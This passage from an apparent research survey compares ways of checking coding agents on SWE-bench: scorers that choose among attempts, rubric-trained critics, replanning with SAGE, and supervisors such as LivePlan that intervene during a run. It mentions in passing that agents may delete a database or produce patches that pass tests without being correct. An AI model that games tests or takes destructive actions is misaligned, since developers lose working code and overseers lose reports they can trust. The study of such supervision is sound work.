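With 32 attempts to choose from, Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 51.6% to 62.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-Max's rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best rival method, which wrote tests for each issue and picked the attempt that did best on them, reached 54.6% and 67.6%. The gains of 10.4 and 7.6 points are similar in size to those from supervision, but they require 32 full runs per task. At MiniMax-M2.5's cost of $0.24 per task in Liu and colleagues' experiment, 32 runs would cost $7.68.

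More attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake, since one wrong run with an inflated score can be chosen over a correct one. Scorers that Shum and colleagues trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew. Run length also mattered, because a scorer limited to 32,000 tokens could read only 12.5% of the runs in full, while one limited to 256,000 could read all of them.

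Scorers that are about equally good at picking the best attempt can differ in how reliable their scores are in general. Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that improved the resolve rate almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. The first scored a successful run above a failed one 76.4% of the time and the second 66.9%, where chance would give 50%. Training agents with the first scorer produced steady improvement, but training with the second collapsed. A supervisor that uses such a score to decide when to intervene needs the first kind, because it has to judge one run with no others to compare it with.

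Scores and tests work well together in training. Shum and colleagues gave a resolved run a reward of 1 plus its score, and gave a run that finished but failed only its score. The agent trained this way reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, wanted a scorer for everyday programming, where hidden tests do not exist. They used about 152,000 pieces of work from users of the agent framework OpenHands. For 4% of these, they could measure how much of the agent's code survived:

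survival = lines still present in the final merged change / lines the agent wrote

If 80 of the agent's 100 lines remain, survival is 0.8. To make use of the other 96%, they had a language model label every piece of work for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, a misunderstood request or a frustrated reply from the user. A critic with 4 billion parameters then learned to predict the features and, where known, the outcome.

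The trained critic ranked work that survived above work that did not 69% of the time. A critic trained only on benchmark runs did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that passing tests differs from being useful to developers. METR's results are consistent with this, but the benchmark critic was also handicapped by its small training set of 4,238 runs. Shum and colleagues' small training sets also produced poor scorers. The benchmark critic did badly even on SWE-bench, where it chose correctly among eight attempts 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

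The best rubric-trained critic raised that figure by 15.9 points, to 73.8%. This gain applies only to the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, because choosing between attempts cannot change the result on the remaining tasks. Over all 500 tasks, the gain is about 4.7 points.

The same critic can reduce the number of attempts by accepting the first one that scores above 0.5. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that this gained 17.7 points on the same 148 tasks with an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight. That gain may be overstated, because the benchmark critic also gained 12.9 points by the same measure, even though it was worse than chance at choosing among attempts.

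### Starting again with a new plan

In SAGE, the agent first attempts the task as usual. A model then reads the run, criticises the approach and writes a new plan, and the agent starts again from the original code with the plan in its prompt. The model isn't told whether the first attempt passed.

Hayashi and colleagues tested mini-swe-agent with the same model acting and planning. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose for all six configurations, by between 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.8 points for GPT-5 at high effort. They also tried different models as planners. GPT-5's plans helped both Claude models more than their own plans did, but GPT-5 did worse with plans from Claude or Gemini than with its own. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that plans from another model are generally better, but GPT-5 writing the best plans is a simpler explanation and fits these results better.

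SAGE was much less successful in Liu and colleagues' comparison. On SWE-bench Pro, it lowered DeepSeek-V3's resolve rate from 21.76% to 18.79% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 52.50% to 50.38%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose, from 13.17% to 18.18%. With DeepSeek-V3, SAGE resolved 19 tasks that had failed but caused failures on 26 that the agent had already resolved. The planner was a stronger model, and the agents followed its detailed plans even when the plans were wrong.

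SAGE's main weakness is that it replaces every first attempt, including the successful ones. With a way to identify the failed attempts and restart only those, SAGE would have brought MiniMax-M2.5 to about 58.6%, slightly above LivePlan's 57.95%. But a plain second attempt rescued 15 of the agent's failures, almost as many as SAGE's 16. So for this agent, knowing when to try again would have helped much more than the new plan.

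### The approaches side by side

| Approach | What it sees | What it can prevent | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-task tests | What the finished code does in the tested cases | Accepting code that fails in those cases | Computing time, once the tests exist | Passing code that fails elsewhere, or rejecting good code over unstated details |
| Review of the patch | The issue, the project and the finished patch | Accepting a patch with a defect the reviewer can find | About $0.005 to $0.09 per review in Shen and colleagues' tests | Accepting a plausible but wrong patch |
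| Choosing the best attempt | Several finished runs | Submitting a bad attempt when a better one exists | Several full runs, or 32 in SWE-RM's main results | Giving a wrong attempt the highest score |
| Restarting with a new plan | The whole first run | Repeating the mistakes of the first run | Two full runs and a plan | Replacing a success with a failure |
| Supervision during the run | The issue and the unfinished run | Wasted steps, harmful actions and faulty submissions | With LivePlan, from 17% less than an unsupervised run to three times as much | Misdiagnosing the problem or disturbing a sound run |

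Only supervision can stop an action before it does damage. This matters little on SWE-bench, where the scoring program starts from a clean copy of the code, but it matters a lot when an agent can delete a database or publish a package. Supervision can also end a hopeless search early, whereas every other approach in the table requires the first run to finish.

End-of-task checks have better information than a supervisor has during the run. A test can run code that a supervisor sees only half written, and a model that compares finished attempts has the result of each one. These checks also can't distract the agent during its first attempt, so a developer who keeps that attempt can fall back on it. SAGE discards the first patch, so it lacks this fallback.

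### Comparisons at equal cost

Many studies compare a supervised agent with a single unsupervised run, which is usually cheaper. A fairer test gives both sides the same budget. Hayashi and colleagues came close to this for finished runs, with what seems to be GPT-5-mini as the agent:

| Method | Full runs per task | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 58.6% |
| Agent reflects on every step | 1 | 56.0% |
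| Agent judges its result and may try again | 1 or 2 | 58.2% |
| Two runs, model picks the better one | 2 | 59.2% |
| SAGE | 2 | 61.8% |
| Two runs, perfect choice | 2 | 64.8% |

With two runs each, SAGE resolved 13 more tasks than the model that chose between attempts. Choosing perfectly would have added another 15. Reliable tests can be used to make that choice, so they are very valuable when they exist before the work starts. The reflecting agent did worse than one left alone, but it was checking itself, so the result is weak evidence about how a separate, stronger supervisor would perform.

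LivePlan resolved more tasks than SAGE with all three agents and cost less each time, for example $0.15 against $0.23 per task with DeepSeek-V3. Han and colleagues' experiment with a 30B agent also supports checking during the run, since scoring single actions did about as well as several complete runs and took much less time.

If the tests are available in advance, an agent can instead retry each task after failing its tests. MiniMax-M2.5 would have resolved about 58% of the tasks this way, the same as with LivePlan. Retrying would have cost about $0.35 per task, compared with $0.24 for LivePlan, assuming that failed runs cost as much as others. LivePlan works without tests but needs a second model.

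Another option is to use a better agent. On SWE-bench Pro, MiniMax-M2.5 without a supervisor resolved nearly twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Flash with LivePlan, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. A developer free to choose the agent would have gained far more by switching than by adding a supervisor.

The developer could also give the whole task to the supervising model. Liu and colleagues did not run their advisors alone on SWE-bench Pro, and Gandhi and colleagues did not run Opus alone on the tasks it supervised. These missing comparisons matter most when the advice is detailed, because the copying experiment showed that the agent may transcribe the stronger model's fix.

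DeepSeek-V3 with LivePlan cost $0.15 per task and resolved 34.09% of them, so each resolved task cost about $0.44. If GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger model, could resolve 50% on its own, it would match that figure at $0.22 per task and resolve many more issues.

Two studies also test the stronger model by itself. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, the strong models that chose among a weaker agent's proposed actions solved far more tasks alone than the agents they were helping, so the supervisors should have done the work themselves.

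Hayashi and colleagues' results are closer. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified alone and 68.8% in a second run with a plan by GPT-5. That is slightly better than the 66.6% GPT-5 resolved alone in one run. But when GPT-5 also got a second run, with its own plan, it reached 71.4%. Hayashi and colleagues didn't compare the costs, and a cheap agent with an expensive planner could still be better value.

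The most useful missing experiment on supervision during the run would compare four approaches on the same budget: a supervised agent, repeated attempts with a model choosing the best, a single attempt followed by a strong reviewer, and the supervising model working alone. LivePlan's and Cadence's main comparisons include none of the last three. The experiment would also need maintainers or stronger tests to judge the patches, because an approach that scores highest on SWE-bench may only be better at producing patches that pass its tests.
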